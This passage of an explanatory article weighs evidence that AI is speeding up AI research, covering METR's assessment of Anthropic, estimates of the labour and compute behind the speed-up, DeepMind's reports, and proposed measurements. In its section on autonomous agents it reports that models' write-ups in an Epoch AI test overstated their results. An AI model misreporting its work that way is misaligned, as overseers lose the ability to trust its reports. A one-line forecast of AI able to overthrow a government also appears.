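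A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI cannot cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that good measures already exist, such as a model's error on unseen text or how fast it masters a new video game. He also cited a study he had paid for, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better network designs did. Most of the gains in data came from improved filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

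These are good answers to Wu, but they do not remove the bottleneck in computing power for experiments.

Ege Erdil, who made the case for that bottleneck at Epoch AI and now works at Google DeepMind, remains more doubtful. In April 2025, he told Patel that human-level AI was about three decades away. By the debate of November 27, 2026, his median for full automation was 2040. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts Erdil's chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Erdil gave 10% to 20% over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence does not justify high confidence that software-only feedback can run for many orders of magnitude on fixed chips and roughly fixed data.

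Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, put the chance above 50%. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives an estimate between theirs, though for a somewhat different question. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

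Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% is not huge, and that either figure warrants a serious plan. Their predictions for 2027 differ more. According to Patel's summary, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the video-game store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

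## What has happened since AI began to do AI research

Forecasters revised their dates in November 2026 largely because of a METR study that looked for signs of feedback in Anthropic's internal records. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably the main reason. Other evidence from the same months is less favourable to the proponents.

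### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they did not try the unreleased models themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company.

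The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimates that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. The unreleased models affect the result, since an earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

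The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make the recent pace look more impressive.

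METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also draws on evidence it could not publish. Its team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, so it may overstate progress in open-ended work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. AI was mostly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although some researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

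### Bottlenecks and redactions

METR also looked for the obstacles that critics of an intelligence explosion predict. According to Mowshowitz, it observed no bottleneck or steep diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this conclusion covers the next year.

Outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic redacted the analysis. The company had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which outsiders would need to calculate Anthropic's returns parameter, r.

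Even if METR is right, returns could be diminishing fast enough to prevent an explosion but too slowly to detect in a year of noisy test scores. At an r of 0.9, with no penalty for parallel work, software-only feedback slows down, but each doubling of efficiency takes only about 8% longer than the last.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic had already set a threshold for this kind of speed-up in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing the risks of its models. In Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or some other input.

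In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two but called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

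In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. That judgment is therefore partly a forecast and does not confirm that AI has already doubled the pace.

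### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Her inference has three steps:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to provide all the extra growth in effective compute. Had the two contributed equally in the past, algorithms would now need to improve three times as fast. Had algorithms contributed two-thirds, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
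2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a Cobb–Douglas formula that weights them equally, algorithms that improve two to three times as fast need four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, Cotra guesses, the speed-up of labour has to be around tenfold.

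The last step can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose research effort had to double every year to maintain the old pace, and new staff and chips provided that doubling. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, effort has to double 2.5 times a year, and AI must supply the other one and a half doublings. If labour has half the weight in research effort, that requires three extra doublings of labour a year. An AI speed-up of labour that started at 6.25-fold would have to reach 10.5-fold after three months and 50-fold after a year just to maintain the new pace.

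Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to putting every researcher at Anthropic in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

Her figure is close to the staff's own estimates. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In METR's 2025 trial with software developers, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

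To avoid relying on self-reports, Kwa (2026) started from the amount of code produced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helped with nothing else, a Cobb–Douglas formula gives a total output about 2.8 (√8) times as high. The figure falls to around 2 if AI-written code takes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. Kwa also warns that some of the new code may be barely useful.

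These figures are well below ten, but they date from before Anthropic's autumn models, and any help with tasks other than coding would raise them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was also sceptical of the company's claims in the spring. In Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making every employee work four times as fast at everything. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year. METR's central estimate is far above that, which counts in the proponents' favour because it surprised someone who knows the subject well.

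Cotra writes in her subtitle that naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her third step gives a reason to doubt that it will compound. Staff estimates rose from about 4 in March to 12 in October, or roughly 6.6-fold per year. In the invented example, labour has to speed up eightfold a year to hold the new pace, so this rise would fall slightly short. However, the two polls asked somewhat different questions, and a slower rise in difficulty would reverse the result.

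### Chips for experiments

Cotra's second step assumes that computing power for experiments has not grown faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably has. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to increase computing power for experiments in proportion. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is separate from that used for experiments.

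Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's, in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up, measured in doublings, and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the total acceleration that METR attributed to AI. This reduces AI's share to 44% and assigns 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

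The same reasoning would lower Cotra's tenfold figure. With Greenblatt's weights and no extra chips, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labour at the start. If research compute rises along with labour, 2.5 times as much of each is enough.

Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, quotes an employee who felt limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. But Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of what it did. Chips may also have become more expensive as the company needed more of them, since it would have to buy them or take them from training and paying customers. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of extra computing rose about 2.5-fold each time its use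 doubled. That is a steep rise, so the objection probably survives in a weaker form.

A company may have bought those chips because AI made them worth buying. If so, AI caused the whole speed-up, and Tadepalli's split describes which inputs produced it. The split matters most for software-only feedback, because with a fixed stock of chips the contribution from extra research compute would disappear. It matters less for the next year or two if Anthropic can keep adding chips. Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year raises research input about 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI, though part of that growth was already part of the old trend.

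### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment.

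This is the best evidence against a general acceleration, since it comes from another leading developer that uses AI heavily. It also shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much research has sped up.

Google DeepMind's account changed within two months. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's head, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. By recursive self-improvement he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The interview appeared on November 29, after the company released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks.

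The speed-up may have begun in the autumn, or AI may have become important to the work without speeding up overall progress. Frequent releases do not settle this, because a company can release models more often by making each improvement smaller. An executive's general impression is weaker evidence than the index, and a new reading of the index would show whether the trend has changed.

### Agents that work alone

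In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could do research with little human help. The task was to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

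In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

The sample is small, with one method and two questions, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, the results fit METR's finding that AI at Anthropic mainly helps people and rarely makes major advances alone. A company can double its pace this way if its researchers choose the ideas and AI quickly carries them out.

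Going much faster may require AI to make more of the choices. If judgement used to take a fifth of a researcher's time, speeding up everything else could never make the researcher ten times as fast. People can partly avoid this limit by trying many ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Brinsa reports that, according to one of METR's interviewees, researchers used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now they try far more. But this uses more computing power, so Tadepalli's point applies again.

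### Three paths from a doubled pace

An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep speeding up. Anthropic's doubling means an advance of a given size now takes half as long as before, but the next advance might take as long as this one. AI may have sped up progress mainly by taking over coding, which a company can automate only once. Better models might then help less and less as people's judgement or scarce chips hold back the rest of the work.

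Progress has sped up before for reasons other than feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers whether a jump in Anthropic's scores was a fluke or came from a one-off increase in computing power, a gain in the skills that agents need, or the start of a feedback loop.

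The table shows three invented paths that all begin at twice the old pace in October 2026. On the first, the gain over the old pace halves every six months. On the second, the pace stays the same, and on the third, it doubles every year.

| Date | Fading | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.8 |
| October 2027 | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |
| April 2028 | 1.1 | 2 | 5.7 |

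By April 2027, the three paths range from 1.5 to 2.8, a spread exactly as wide as METR's current 95% interval, so we would learn little from a single new estimate of the same precision. By October 2027, the accelerating path would be twice as fast as the steady one and more than three times as fast as the fading one, so researchers should see the difference if they can still measure it. That may be difficult, because the best models already answer most questions on many tests. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

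### Measurements that would tell them apart

Randomised experiments could avoid some of these problems. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured goal, so it cannot show how much AI research as a whole has sped up.

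METR could repeat the experiment with each new model. Feedback would look stronger if each generation brought at least as large a speed-up as the last and arrived sooner. Smaller or later gains would suggest levelling off. Tests like Epoch AI's could show whether AI is learning to invent methods, if each test uses a method too new for the models to know.

Comparing companies would also help, but it requires separate figures for each, as Todd illustrates with revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. But OpenAI's revenue had grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total sped up mainly because Anthropic became a larger share of it. An average of AI capabilities across companies could mislead in the same way.

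To separate AI's contribution from that of chips, researchers need to know how much computing power goes into experiments. Anthropic has proposed publishing how it allocates its compute and how much of its AI research is done by AI, and it plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. Tadepalli's explanation would fail if progress kept accelerating while research compute grew at its old rate. If the pace rose only when research compute did, the case for software-only feedback would be much weaker.

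The most direct test would measure r by comparing algorithmic gains with research effort over several generations of models. If r stayed clearly above 1 after accounting for chips, that would support continuing acceleration, while a falling r would support the critics. Anthropic showed estimates of algorithmic progress to METR but did not let METR publish them.
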